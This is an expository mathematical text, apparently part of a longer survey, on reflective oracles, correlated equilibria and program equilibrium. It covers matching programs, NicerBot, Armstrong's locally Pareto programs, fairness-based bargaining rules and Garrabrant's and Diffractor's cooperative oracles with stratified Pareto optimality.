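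Convexity and linear inequalities also make it easier to choose a good equilibrium, because linear programming is a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. In Chicken, let s be the probability that both swerve, u and v the probabilities of the two unequal outcomes, and c the probability of a crash. The total payoff is 12s + 9u + 9v, and the constraints are s ≤ 2u, s ≤ 2v, 2c ≤ u, 2c ≤ v and s + u + v + c = 1. The maximum total is 10.5, or 5.25 for each player.

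In the Stag Hunt, the same method selects joint stag hunting. But reflectivity alone doesn't, so someone still has to choose D. Every lottery between the stag and hare equilibria is reflective, including one that always picks hare.

Combining noise with a shared draw can destroy convexity. In *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, Huang, Kline and Man (2025) study a mediator who occasionally sends the wrong suggestions, and keep the equilibria that survive as the error rate shrinks to zero. The surviving equilibria never use weakly dominated actions, so in the earlier game both players would again grab. These equilibria form a finite collection of convex sets, but an average of equilibria from different sets may not survive. One of their three-player games has two outcomes that survive, but no lottery between them survives.

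### Finding a reflective distribution

Taylor conjectured that an algorithm can find an approximately reflective distribution over a finite set of queries in polynomial time. She suggested reducing the problem to finding an approximate correlated equilibrium. If we treat every machine as a player, its options as actions and their scores as payoffs, the reflectivity condition is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

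Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, note that randomised procedures based on players' regret about past choices find an approximate correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of players. These procedures need only the payoffs for particular combinations of actions. Taylor's conjecture therefore holds for randomised algorithms when the queries are already written out and their scores are quick to compute. In an approximate correlated equilibrium, no machine could raise its average score by more than a small amount by changing how it responds to its answers.

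Hart and Nisan prove that algorithms restricted to looking up payoffs need both randomness and approximation to be efficient. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010) gives an efficient method for exact equilibria, but the method needs a fast way to calculate expected payoffs when players randomise independently. Neither approach is designed to find the best equilibrium. The linear program that finds it has a variable for every combination of answers, so 30 machines with two options each require more than a billion variables.

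The efficient methods, like Taylor's queries, also depend on each player having few enough actions to list. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player chooses a point in a high-dimensional region. In these games, computing a correlated equilibrium to fine precision can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a problem that computer scientists believe has no polynomial-time algorithm. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) lists how hard this computation is as an open question for games with several moves, where a strategy is a whole plan of action.

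### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma still ends in defection

Noise makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because E returns 1 with probability 3/8 however often the opponent cooperates. A shared draw makes no difference either, because defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever a player infers about its opponent from the answer "cooperate". That answer is therefore never correct. For the same reason, no correlated equilibrium uses a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do.

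This holds even if both players always receive the same answer, for the same reason that cooperating with a twin is not ratifiable. The workshop's evidential equilibria do allow mutual cooperation, because each player compares its expected payoff given one action with its expected payoff given another.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Aumann uses, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The players could do better than mutual cooperation by tossing a shared coin to decide who defects, which would give each of them 3 on average. But the player chosen to cooperate would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both defect and get 1.

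## Programs that respond to predictions without maximising

Best-responding agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even with a noisy oracle or a shared random draw, because they only compare payoffs. A program can instead use the same oracle to find how likely its opponent is to cooperate, and base its own behaviour on that probability without comparing payoffs. Two such programs can cooperate under an ordinary reflective oracle, but whether they do may depend on which oracle they share.

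### Copying a probability exactly

The simplest such program, the matching program, cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. One call to the oracle isn't enough, since O(M, 1/2) is 1 whether M returns 1 with probability 0.6 or 0.9. The program has to combine repeated calls with coin flips.

Let q be the opponent's probability of cooperating. If the program could draw a number r evenly from 0 to 1 and cooperate whenever r was below q, it would cooperate with probability exactly q. It can settle the comparison without knowing either number in full:

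1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1. Query the oracle about the midpoint to learn which half contains q.
2. Flip a fair coin to decide which half contains r.
3. If r is in the lower half and q in the upper, cooperate. In the opposite case, defect. If both are in the same half, repeat the steps on that half.

The coin and the oracle disagree half the time, so the program needs two rounds on average. Ties don't change how often it cooperates. If q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may pick either half, but its later answers converge to 1/2 from that side, so the program still cooperates half the time.

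The same method produces any computable response that varies continuously with q. The program narrows down q until every value the response could still take lies on one side of r. A response that jumps can instead come directly from an oracle call. For example, a program that returns O(M, 1/2) defects when M's probability is below 1/2 and cooperates when it is above. At exactly 1/2, the oracle may give it any probability of cooperating, which fills the gap in the graph at the jump.

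Both kinds of response meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. If every player's program meets them, there is at least one outcome in which each program responds as written to correct predictions of the others' outputs. The equilibrium set is the set of all such outcomes. For best-responding agents, these are the Nash equilibria, but the equilibrium set of other programs can include efficient outcomes that are not Nash equilibria.

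### The matching program and its opponents

Let p and q be the two players' probabilities of cooperating. With the payoffs used so far, the first player earns 1 − p + 3q on average, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. For two matching programs, the only condition is that p = q, so every common probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the extension theorem gives a reflective oracle for each. Depending on the oracle, each program's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 3.

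| Opponent of the matching program | Consistent probabilities of cooperating | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Another matching program | Any common value | 1 to 3 |
| A copy that cooperates slightly less than its opponent | Both 0 | 1 |
| A best-responding agent | Both 0 | 1 |
| A program that always cooperates | Both 1 | 3 |

The second row shows how fragile cooperation is. Suppose the opponent aims to cooperate one percentage point less often than the matching program. If the matching program cooperated 80% of the time, the opponent would do so 79% of the time, and the matching program would then have to drop to 79% as well. No positive probability satisfies both programs, so even this small difference ends all cooperation. A best-responding agent defects whatever the oracle predicts, so the matching program defects too.

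An opponent that could choose its program in advance would have good reason to choose a cooperative one, since each unit of cooperation costs it 1 and wins back 3. A weaker response would also be enough. If a program raised its cooperation by k for each unit of its opponent's, cooperating would pay whenever 3k exceeded 1. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, derive a similar threshold for learners that each adjust a number, where a player's chance of cooperating depends on both numbers. Let γ be the weight on the opponent's number relative to the player's own. Starting near the midpoint, selfish learning leads towards cooperation when γ exceeds

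(T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. For the payoffs here, this is (4 + 1 − 3 − 0)/(3 + 4 − 1 − 0) = 1/3. When the learners also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, those that began with no response did not reliably find the cooperative setting.

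The best-responding agent can't make use of this incentive, because it holds the matching program's probability fixed.

### Removing the dependence on the oracle

Jessica Taylor suggested a small change that makes two matching programs cooperate under every reflective oracle. Her program, NicerBot, cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise matches its opponent. If two NicerBots cooperate with probability x, then x = ε + (1 − ε)x, which only x = 1 satisfies. The change makes NicerBot do slightly worse against a program that always defects. With ε at 1%, it earns 0.99 on average instead of 1.

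Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, objects in *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. The objection depends on how NicerBot is written. Garrabrant's version adds ε to the opponent's probability of cooperating, so an opponent can cooperate with probability 1 − ε, still receive full cooperation, and earn 3 + ε. Taylor's version cooperates fully only if its opponent does, and for small ε an opponent that cooperates less than fully loses more than it gains.

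Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, studies essentially Taylor's version without an oracle. The program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other, but each level of simulation has a chance ε of stopping, so the chain ends with probability 1. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move.

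Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a program that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and never loses even ε to a defector. No program that responds only to predicted probabilities can do both. To lose nothing against a constant defector, a program must defect when the oracle predicts that both players will defect. But then mutual defection is an equilibrium between two copies of the program, and under some reflective oracle both will defect.

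Garrabrant avoids this problem by giving each player a sample prediction of the other's move, instead of only a probability, together with the other's sample prediction of its own move, and so on. Each program also specifies a move to make when it has no prediction. To evaluate a game, one player moves without a prediction, the other responds to that move, the first responds to that response, and so on. The long-run frequencies of the moves become the predictions. A program that cooperates when it has no prediction, and otherwise copies the predicted move, cooperates with its copy every time. It also never cooperates more often than its opponent. The starting rule determines the fixed point, so the players no longer need a favourable oracle. But a commenter points out that the long-run behaviour can be uncomputable, and that an opponent could cooperate whenever the chain of predictions is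 finite and defect when it is infinite.

### Armstrong's programs

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, designed programs that look for changes that would benefit both players and push play in that direction. The programs use the oracle to estimate each player's probabilities to within a small error δ, and they don't inspect each other's code.

The first program, LP (for "locally Pareto"), searches for a pair of actions, one for each player, such that making both slightly more likely would raise both payoffs. If such a pair exists, LP takes its own action from the pair with probability ε, which is much larger than δ, and otherwise acts as the oracle predicted. If no such pair exists, LP acts as predicted.

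A prediction that leaves room for joint improvement therefore can't be correct. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the oracle predicts that two LPs each cooperate with probability 0.5. Raising both probabilities by the same small amount d would raise each payoff by 2d, so each LP cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, not 0.5 as predicted. Some reflective oracle must exist, so the consistent outcomes are those with no room for joint improvement, up to a small error. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are the outcomes in which at least one player always cooperates.

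That includes some bad ones. Against a program that always defects, LP has to cooperate, and it earns 0 while the defector earns 4. Two LPs with trivially different code may also end up this way, depending on the oracle. (If their code is literally identical, they cooperate equally often, so both cooperate.)

The second program, neLP, is a "non-exploitable" version of LP. It defects if its predicted payoff is clearly below its minimax value, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does, and otherwise behaves like LP. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax value is 1, which neLP can guarantee by defecting. Against a constant defector, it cooperates with a probability of only about δ. Two neLPs still reach an efficient outcome, but neither can earn less than 1. One always cooperates, and the other cooperates at least a third of the time. In the most unequal case, the first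 earns 1 and the second about 3.67.

Raising the minimum to get a better deal can backfire. If both programs require a payoff of at least 2, the oracle can predict mutual defection. The predicted payoff of 1 is below both minimums, so both programs defect, as predicted. Armstrong therefore replaces the minimum with an allowable region of payoffs whose tip touches the mutual-defection point. A program falls back on defection only if the predicted payoffs are clearly outside its region. If the oracle predicts mutual defection, the program still shifts play slightly towards higher payoffs.

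Suppose each program measures both players' gains over mutual defection. A moderate program allows any outcome in which its own gain is at least half the other's, while a greedy program requires its own to be at least one and a half times the other's.

| Programs | Payoff to the first | Payoff to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate and moderate | 2.14 to 3.29 | 2.14 to 3.29 |
| Greedy and moderate | 3.18 to 3.29 | 2.14 to 2.45 |
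| Greedy and greedy | 1 | 1 |

The regions of two greedy programs meet only at the tip, so both defect. If two moderate programs would split the gains equally, choosing which program to write is itself a game of Chicken, because a greedy program does well against a moderate one but very badly against another greedy one. Armstrong suspects that, in general, a program that does better against some opponents will do worse against others.

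### Where small steps fail

LP and neLP look only for small improvements, which in the Stag Hunt can lead away from the outcome that is best for both hunters. If the hunters hunt stag with probabilities p and q, raising both by a small amount d changes each hunter's payoff by about (4(p + q) − 3)d. This is a gain only if p + q is above 3/4, or above 3/8 each when the probabilities are equal. Below that point, lowering both by d helps both hunters. When both always hunt hare, no small change helps both, so two LPs or two neLPs can stay there and earn 3 each instead of 4.

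LP can even get stuck at the turning point. If both hunt stag with probability 3/8, no small step helps both, and each earns about 2.44, less than the 3 a hunter can guarantee by hunting hare. The minimax check therefore rules out this outcome for neLP, but neLP can still end up hunting hare.

Armstrong's remedy is a program, P, that raises its probability of hunting stag when that probability is below 3/8, even though this lowers its payoff at first. Two copies of P then reach the point from which small steps lead both to hunt stag. If P is designed to go up to 3/4 by itself, it can get an LP to hunt stag too. But against a program that always hunts hare, this P would hunt stag alone three quarters of the time and get a payoff of only 3/4.

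LP also can't find improvements that need a shared coin, such as the one that decides who defects in Aumann's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players act independently. Armstrong's last program, GP (for "globally Pareto"), can find them because it assumes a public random signal that both players see before they act. If the predicted play is inefficient, GP picks a target on the efficient frontier, which may be a lottery, and plays its part of that target on a small set of signal values. Unlike a best-responding agent, GP never checks whether it would gain by defecting when its part is to cooperate.

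GP works only if both players attach the same signal values to the same parts of the target. Armstrong has GP choose these values at random, but if each player chose new ones with private coin flips, its average action would not depend on the signal.

Shared randomness also helps programs that simulate each other without an oracle. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that Oesterheld's program breaks down with three players, because each simulation would start nearly two more on average and the number would grow without end. Programs that read the same random sequence can use it to agree on how deep the simulations go. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can then reach any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its minimax value. Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't reach every outcome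 that is possible for programs that read each other's code. With an oracle, programs don't need to simulate each other, but GP still needs a public signal to correlate its actions with another player's.

### Dividing the gains

Efficiency leaves open who gets what, and a program that accepts any efficient outcome invites others to take nearly everything. The Ultimatum Game isolates this problem. Suppose the sum is $100 and the responder considers $50 fair. A responder that accepts every positive offer will get tiny ones, while one that demands $90 gets nothing from a proposer who is equally greedy. A more moderate rule is to reject an offer of x dollars, when x is below 50, with probability

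y(50 − x)/(100 − x), where y is between 1 and 2.

The proposer keeps 100 − x if the responder accepts, so an offer of x earns the proposer (100 − x) − y(50 − x) on average. When y = 1, the average is $50 for every offer below the fair one, so the proposer gains nothing by offering less. When y is above 1, each dollar withheld costs the proposer y − 1 on average, so $50 is the best offer. At y = 2 the responder always rejects an offer of zero, and a higher y would give a rejection probability above 1.

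Suppose the proposer believes that a 60/40 split is fair. With y = 1, the responder rejects it with probability 10/60, or one time in six. The proposer then gets 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average and the responder gets 40 × 5/6 = 33⅓. They lose a sixth of the money on average, whereas a responder that rejected every offer it considered unfair would lose all of it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the rule, which accepts this split with slightly less than 5/6 probability so that the proposer does strictly worse than with a fair offer. At exactly 5/6, a best-responding proposer is indifferent between the two offers, so the oracle may have it make either one.

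People behave in a roughly similar way. The reference page *Ultimatum Game* lists how often responders in one experiment accepted each offer out of $10:

| Offer | Accepted under the rule with y = 1 | Accepted in the experiment | Proposer's average in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

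The rejection rates for unequal offers correspond to values of y between about 1.3 and 1.9, and the equal split was narrowly the proposer's best offer.

### Bargaining across different ideas of fairness

The rule applies a principle from Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Under this principle, a player accepts an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under the one that player considers fair. Suppose you think payoffs of 12 each are fair, the other player thinks 11 for you and 13 for them is fair, and you both get 8 if bargaining fails. You would refuse 11 for you and 13 for them, because accepting would reward people for skewed ideas of fairness. You could accept 10 for you and 11 for them, since the other player would get less than the 12 you were willing to give. Both of you would still get more than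 8.

In the comments, Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other considers fair for them, which here means 11 for you and 12 for the other player. This is better for both than 10 and 11. But your payoff no longer depends on what you declare fair for the other player, so you could punish them, or threaten to, without lowering it. One commenter therefore preferred Yudkowsky's version, in which even a slight penalty gives the other player a reason to be fair.

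Garrabrant turned the principle into a procedure for programs with an oracle in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a post on "nonexploited bargaining". Each player has a fair set, which is the set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. This set must consist of the fixed points of a response that meets Kakutani's conditions, so the player must have some non-exploited reply to anything the others do. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that all the players' fair sets share at least one outcome, and the procedure picks a Pareto-efficient outcome from those they share.

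Garrabrant uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players cooperate. If each player accepts any outcome in which it cooperates no more often than the other, the first player's fair set is p ≤ q and the second's is q ≤ p. These sets overlap where p = q, as with two matching programs, and the best point in the overlap is full cooperation.

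In another example, each player believes it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. For each unit that it falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to fall at least a tenth of a unit short of 0.8. In terms of probabilities, the first player accepts an outcome if

p ≤ (40q + 23)/70,

and the second applies the same condition with p and q exchanged. The best point in the overlap is p = q = 23/30, where each player earns about 0.77. Two of Armstrong's greedy programs would have ended in mutual defection, but here each player accepts worse and worse bargains as long as the other also loses, so they keep more than three quarters of the gains.

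The procedure does not narrow down the outcome when one player always cooperates. If the other player's only rule is never to cooperate more often than its opponent, it can cooperate with any probability, and every resulting outcome is efficient. The strict matching program would cooperate with probability 1.

### A general rule and a fair point

Best response is a single rule that works in every game, but nobody has found a comparable rule that produces programs like these. Matching suits the Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperation is worth the same to both players. In one version of Chicken, swerving always pays 2, going straight pays 3 if the other driver swerves, and a crash pays 0. Two drivers who go straight with the same probability do best when that probability is 1/6. A matching program for this game needs an extra clause that makes it go straight whenever the other driver swerves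 more than 5/6 of the time, and someone has to calculate that threshold specifically for this game.

A general rule should also take advantage of opponents that allow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent might cooperate ten percentage points more often than the program it faces, up to 100%. The best reply is to cooperate 90% of the time, which earns 3.1, but the matching program cooperates fully and earns 3. It is also unclear how harshly to punish an opponent that cooperates slightly less. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld said that game theory does not settle how much to punish an opponent who defects 5% more, and that papers on the subject mostly leave this informal.

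The fair point is also left unspecified, since Yudkowsky's principle assumes a "magical" solution that identifies it. Equalising the players' gains doesn't work in general, because a player's utilities have no fixed scale. Doubling all of one player's utilities leaves its choices unchanged but moves the point where the gains are equal. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they get without a deal, avoids that problem, but nobody knows of a natural program that would reach it. Choosing how much to demand also involves a tradeoff, because more opponents refuse high demands and more take advantage of low ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, works on changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. Such changes reduce the harm from failed bargains without requiring the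 parties to agree on what is fair.

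## Cooperative oracles: choosing a Pareto-efficient fixed point

Programs can use bargaining rules to decide which outcomes to accept, but when several outcomes satisfy every player's rule, the oracle determines which one occurs. *Cooperative Oracles*, the 2017 series in which Garrabrant set out his bargaining procedure, proposes choosing an oracle that makes this outcome Pareto-efficient. Garrabrant developed the idea with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, and a researcher who writes as Diffractor extended it in 2018. The players' programs don't change and the oracle's answers must still be correct, so efficiency is used only to choose between fixed points. For example, two matching programs can cooperate with any common probability, but under a cooperative oracle they cooperate with probability 1.

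### Why efficiency for all programs rules nothing out

An oracle can be good or bad for a program only if the program has preferences, so the proposal gives each program, or player, a utility function. Garrabrant imagines this function as a comment in the program's source code. Diffractor makes it a second program that always halts with 0 or 1, and defines the player's utility as the probability that this second program returns 1. The second program may query the oracle about other players, so a player's utility can depend on what the others do.

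The simplest criterion, Pareto efficiency for all programs at once, does not narrow the choice of reflective oracle. For every utility program, there is another that runs it and returns the opposite, so any change of oracle that helps one player hurts another with opposed preferences. No oracle is therefore a Pareto improvement on any other, and all of them are efficient.

A single opponent is enough to cause this problem. Garrabrant adds a third player to the Prisoner's Dilemma who takes no actions and receives minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. Diffractor describes a similar player as a jailer who wants the prisoners to serve as much time as possible. If two matching programs cooperate with probability x, each earns 1 + 2x and the jailer gets −(2 + 4x). Raising x hurts the jailer and lowering it hurts the prisoners, so every value of x is Pareto-efficient for the three players.

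### Dependency and stratified improvements

The proposed remedy covers only the players in a game. One player depends on another if its program or its utility function may query the oracle about the other. If A depends on B and B depends on C, then A depends on C. Every player depends on itself. The two prisoners depend on each other. The jailer depends on both prisoners, because their actions determine its payoff, but neither prisoner depends on the jailer.

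*Cooperative Oracles* uses this relation to define a stratified Pareto improvement, which is always an improvement for a particular player. A change of outcome is a stratified improvement for player i if it meets three conditions:

- **Gain:** player i is better off.
- **No harm:** no player that i depends on is worse off.
- **No side effects:** every player that does not depend on i acts as before.

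An outcome is stratified Pareto-optimal if no other consistent outcome is a stratified improvement on it for any player i. Diffractor applies the same test to reflective oracles instead of outcomes, except that players that don't depend on i must keep the same utility but may change their actions.

Suppose the two matching programs cooperate half the time. The table compares a change to full cooperation, as an improvement for one prisoner, with the reverse change, as an improvement for the jailer.

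| Condition | For a prisoner, from x = 1/2 to x = 1 | For the jailer, from x = 1 to x = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Met: 2 rises to 3 | Met: −6 rises to −4 |
| No harm | Met: the other prisoner also gains | Not met: both prisoners lose 1 |
| No side effects | Met: all three players depend on this prisoner | Not met: the prisoners don't depend on the jailer, but their actions change |

The prisoners can therefore move to full cooperation even though the jailer loses, and the jailer cannot move them back, so full cooperation is the only stratified optimum.

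Diffractor's formulas reverse the direction of the relation, although the accompanying explanation follows Garrabrant. Taken literally, the formulas would protect the jailer from the prisoners rather than the reverse. Every step towards defection would then be an improvement for the jailer, no step towards cooperation would be an improvement for a prisoner, and mutual defection would be the only optimum.

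Diffractor was right that some stratified improvements are not ordinary Pareto improvements. Neither the no-harm condition nor the no-side-effects condition covers a player who depends on i when i does not depend on that player. When i is a prisoner, the jailer is such a player and may lose any amount. In the comments on Diffractor's version, a reader argued that the definition is stricter than ordinary Pareto improvement because nobody loses: players covered by the first condition cannot lose, and players covered by the second are unaffected. This argument leaves out players covered by neither condition.

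An ordinary Pareto improvement can also fail to be a stratified one. A change that makes the prisoners cooperate and also makes two hunters in an unrelated game hunt stag may be an ordinary Pareto improvement. It is not a stratified improvement for a prisoner, because the hunters don't depend on the prisoners, and it is not one for a hunter either. Each half of the change would be a stratified improvement if made alone. So neither kind of improvement implies the other.

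Without the no-side-effects condition, some games would have no optimum. Suppose two drivers can both keep left or both keep right and don't mind which, while one spectator prefers left and another prefers right. If both drivers keep left, switching to the right would count as an improvement for the second spectator, since the drivers lose nothing and the second spectator doesn't depend on the first. Switching back would then count as an improvement for the first spectator, so neither outcome would be optimal. The condition rules out both switches because the drivers don't depend on either spectator.

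The definition treats the victims of a game the same way as malicious spectators. If two factories can both save money by dumping waste in a river, the people downstream depend on the factories, but the factories need not depend on them, so dumping is a stratified improvement for each factory, however much the people downstream lose.

### An endless chain of players

With finitely many players, a stratified optimum always exists. Garrabrant proves this by starting with a group of players who depend only on each other and picking an outcome that is Pareto-efficient for them among their consistent outcomes. The proof then fixes their behaviour and repeats the step for the next group, until no players are left. Later choices cannot upset earlier ones, because the earlier players don't depend on the later ones.

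This proof starts from a lowest layer, which an infinite set of players may not have. Garrabrant's example has one player for every integer. Each player's utility is its own probability of returning 1. Each player must return 1 with half the previous player's probability, unless that probability is zero, in which case any probability is consistent.

Programs with a reflective oracle can form such a chain. Each program queries the oracle on whether its predecessor returns 1 with probability greater than 0. The program returns 1 if the answer is 0, and if the answer is 1, it uses the matching method and a coin flip to return 1 with half its predecessor's probability. When the predecessor never returns 1, the query is a tie, so the oracle can answer with any odds and the program can return 1 with any probability.

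Positive probabilities double at each step back along the chain, so they must stop before they exceed 1. Either every player's probability is 0, or there is a first player with a positive probability and the values halve from there. Suppose the first is player 5, with probability 1, followed by player 6 with 1/2 and player 7 with 1/4. Then player 4 has a stratified improvement in which its own probability is 1, player 5's is 1/2, player 6's is 1/4 and so on, while everyone before player 4 stays at 0. Players 5, 6 and 7 lose half their utility, but player 4 doesn't depend on them. Player 3 can then make the same change, which lowers player 4's utility, and there is always an earlier player who can do so next, so no outcome is optimal for everyone.

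Garrabrant fixes the problem by adding limits. An outcome is almost stratified Pareto-optimal for a player if stratified Pareto-optimal outcomes for that player come arbitrarily close to it. Player 5 cannot improve on an outcome in which an earlier player already has a positive probability of returning 1. If the chain starts at player −10 with probability 1, player 5 has probability 1/32,768. As the starting point moves further back, every player's probability approaches 0. The outcome in which nobody returns 1 is therefore almost stratified Pareto-optimal for every player.

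It is the only such outcome, and it is the worst possible one for all the players. Garrabrant acknowledges that the weaker notion may seem unnatural, but thinks it is the most one could hope for. On this view, because the players respond to each other continuously, an outcome should fail the test only if someone can point out an improvement "in a continuous way".

Adding the limits makes a general existence proof possible. For any finite list of players, the layered method finds an outcome that is optimal for everyone on the list. In the chain, for example, one can start at the earliest player listed. The outcomes that are almost optimal for a given player form a closed set, meaning one that contains all its limits. The space of consistent outcomes is compact, so if every finite collection of these closed sets shares a point, all of them share one. Some outcome is therefore almost optimal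 for every player at once. The argument fails for exact optimality because the sets of optimal outcomes may not be closed.

### From outcomes to oracles

Diffractor extended the argument from outcomes to oracles and concluded that some reflective oracle is almost stratified optimal for all players. A stronger theorem shows that some such oracle is also exactly optimal for every player in a well-founded group. A group is a set of players who all depend on each other. It is well-founded if it is finite and its members query the oracle only about each other or about players in other well-founded groups, so that following the dependencies down from group to group always ends. The two prisoners form one such group and the jailer forms another, but the players in the endless chain do not belong to any. Diffractor calls an oracle with both properties a strong cooperative oracle, shortened below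 to "cooperative oracle".

These theorems say that efficient oracles exist, but not which outcomes they can produce. A further theorem covers that for games that meet the following conditions:

- There are finitely many players, each with finitely many possible outputs.
- The players query the oracle only about each other.
- Every program halts with probability 1.
- Each program's output probabilities vary continuously with those of the others.

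Under these conditions, every point in the equilibrium set is the outcome under some reflective oracle. As a corollary, every Pareto-efficient point in the set is the outcome under some cooperative oracle.

The continuity condition excludes programs that jump from one response to another, as best-responding agents do. At the jump, the response depends on how the oracle breaks a tie. Kakutani's theorem requires that a mixture of two possible responses also be possible. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* (Diffractor, January 2018) describes a program that violates this requirement.

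In that example, player A flips a fair coin, and player B queries the oracle on (A, 1/2), which is a tie. If the answer is 0, B plays move 3. If it is 1, B repeats the query, then plays move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability y, B plays moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities y², y(1 − y) and 1 − y.

| Oracle's probability of answering 1 | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
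|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| None (average of the two rows above) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.79 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

To match the average on move 1, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.79, which would make the other two moves wrong. An equilibrium set that included the average as a possible response would therefore contain an outcome that no oracle can produce. Diffractor concluded that the continuity condition is needed until someone finds a better interpretation of these sets of responses.

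Diffractor sketched the existence proofs but left out the full proofs because they were long. Garrabrant had planned five posts but stopped after three because a co-author was preparing a formal paper. When a reader later asked about the paper, Garrabrant referred them to Diffractor's post, and no paper with the full proofs seems to have followed.

For a self-contained game, whose players depend only on each other, the extension result of Wyeth and colleagues for closed sets of programs is enough to show existence without the missing proofs. One can choose an efficient set of correct answers for each such game and extend them all together, since the games don't affect each other.

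The same method shows that a cooperative oracle cannot select an inefficient fixed point for the players of such a game. If it did, one could construct a stratified improvement by replacing its answers about those players with better ones, keeping its answers about every program that doesn't depend on the players, and using the extension theorem to correct the rest.

### What a cooperative oracle does in particular games

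The table shows what happens in four games that appeared earlier. The two drivers' programs differ by an idle instruction, so the unequal outcomes are possible.

| Players | Payoffs at the fixed points | Payoffs under a cooperative oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Matching programs, Prisoner's Dilemma | Anything from 1 to 3 each | 3 each |
| Best-responding agents, Stag Hunt | 3 each or 4 each | 4 each |
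| Best-responding agents, Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 each | 1 each |
| Best-responding agents, Chicken | 4 and 1, 1 and 4, or 2 each | Any of the three |

The matching programs meet all the conditions of the corollary, so some cooperative oracle makes them cooperate fully. Every cooperative oracle does so, because both prisoners would gain from raising any lower common probability of cooperation. With any oracle, a matching program defects against an opponent programmed to cooperate slightly less than it does, because mutual defection is then the only fixed point.

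Each hunter's program changes its output abruptly when the other's probability of hunting stag passes 3/4, so the corollary doesn't cover these programs. But Fallenstein and colleagues proved that every Nash equilibrium of a game between best-responding agents is the outcome under some reflective oracle, so some oracle has both hunt stag. Both hunters' payoffs are 4 under that oracle and 3 in either of the other two equilibria, so every cooperative oracle has them hunt stag.

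In this argument, the comparison machine that each hunter queries counts as part of that hunter and has the same utility function. Whoever selects the oracle compares the equilibria for the hunters, using a criterion that agrees with payoff dominance in this game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only fixed point for best-responding agents. It is therefore Pareto-efficient among the equilibria, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

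In Chicken, Pareto efficiency rules out none of the equilibria. Both unequal equilibria avoid the crashes that coin tossing causes, but the driver who swerves gets 1 instead of the average of 2 from coin tossing, so neither is better for both drivers. A cooperative oracle can therefore still select the coin-tossing equilibrium.

A cooperative oracle can also help players who follow different rules. In the version of Chicken where swerving always gives 2, a best-responding agent might play against the modified matching program, which goes straight whenever the other driver swerves more than 5/6 of the time. At one fixed point, both go straight a third of the time and average 2 each. At another, the matching program goes straight and gets 3, while the best-responding agent swerves and gets 2. The best-responding agent gets 2 at every fixed point, so a cooperative oracle selects the one that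 is best for the matching program.

### When several efficient points remain

Diffractor also considers two friends who want to spend the evening together. One prefers a film and the other a board game at home. If they are together, the friend whose preferred activity they do gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they are apart, whoever is at the film gets 1 and whoever is at home gets 0. Each friend's program picks the activity the other is more likely to pick, and its probabilities shift quickly but continuously as the other's pass 50%.

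There are three fixed points: both see the film, both play the board game, or both choose at random and earn 1.5 each on average. A cooperative oracle rules out the random choice because either shared activity is better for both friends. They therefore end up in the same place, but some cooperative oracles select the film and others the board game, and efficiency gives no reason to prefer either.

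In such cases, Garrabrant's procedure picks an efficient outcome arbitrarily. *Cooperative Oracles* proves that an efficient outcome exists by starting with the outcomes every player considers fair, keeping those that are best for player 1, then, of those, the ones best for player 2, and so on. If this method were used to select an outcome, the first friend on the list would get their preferred activity every time. The outcome would depend on the numbering of the players, just as the result of the search for a limit-computable oracle depends on the order of the queries.

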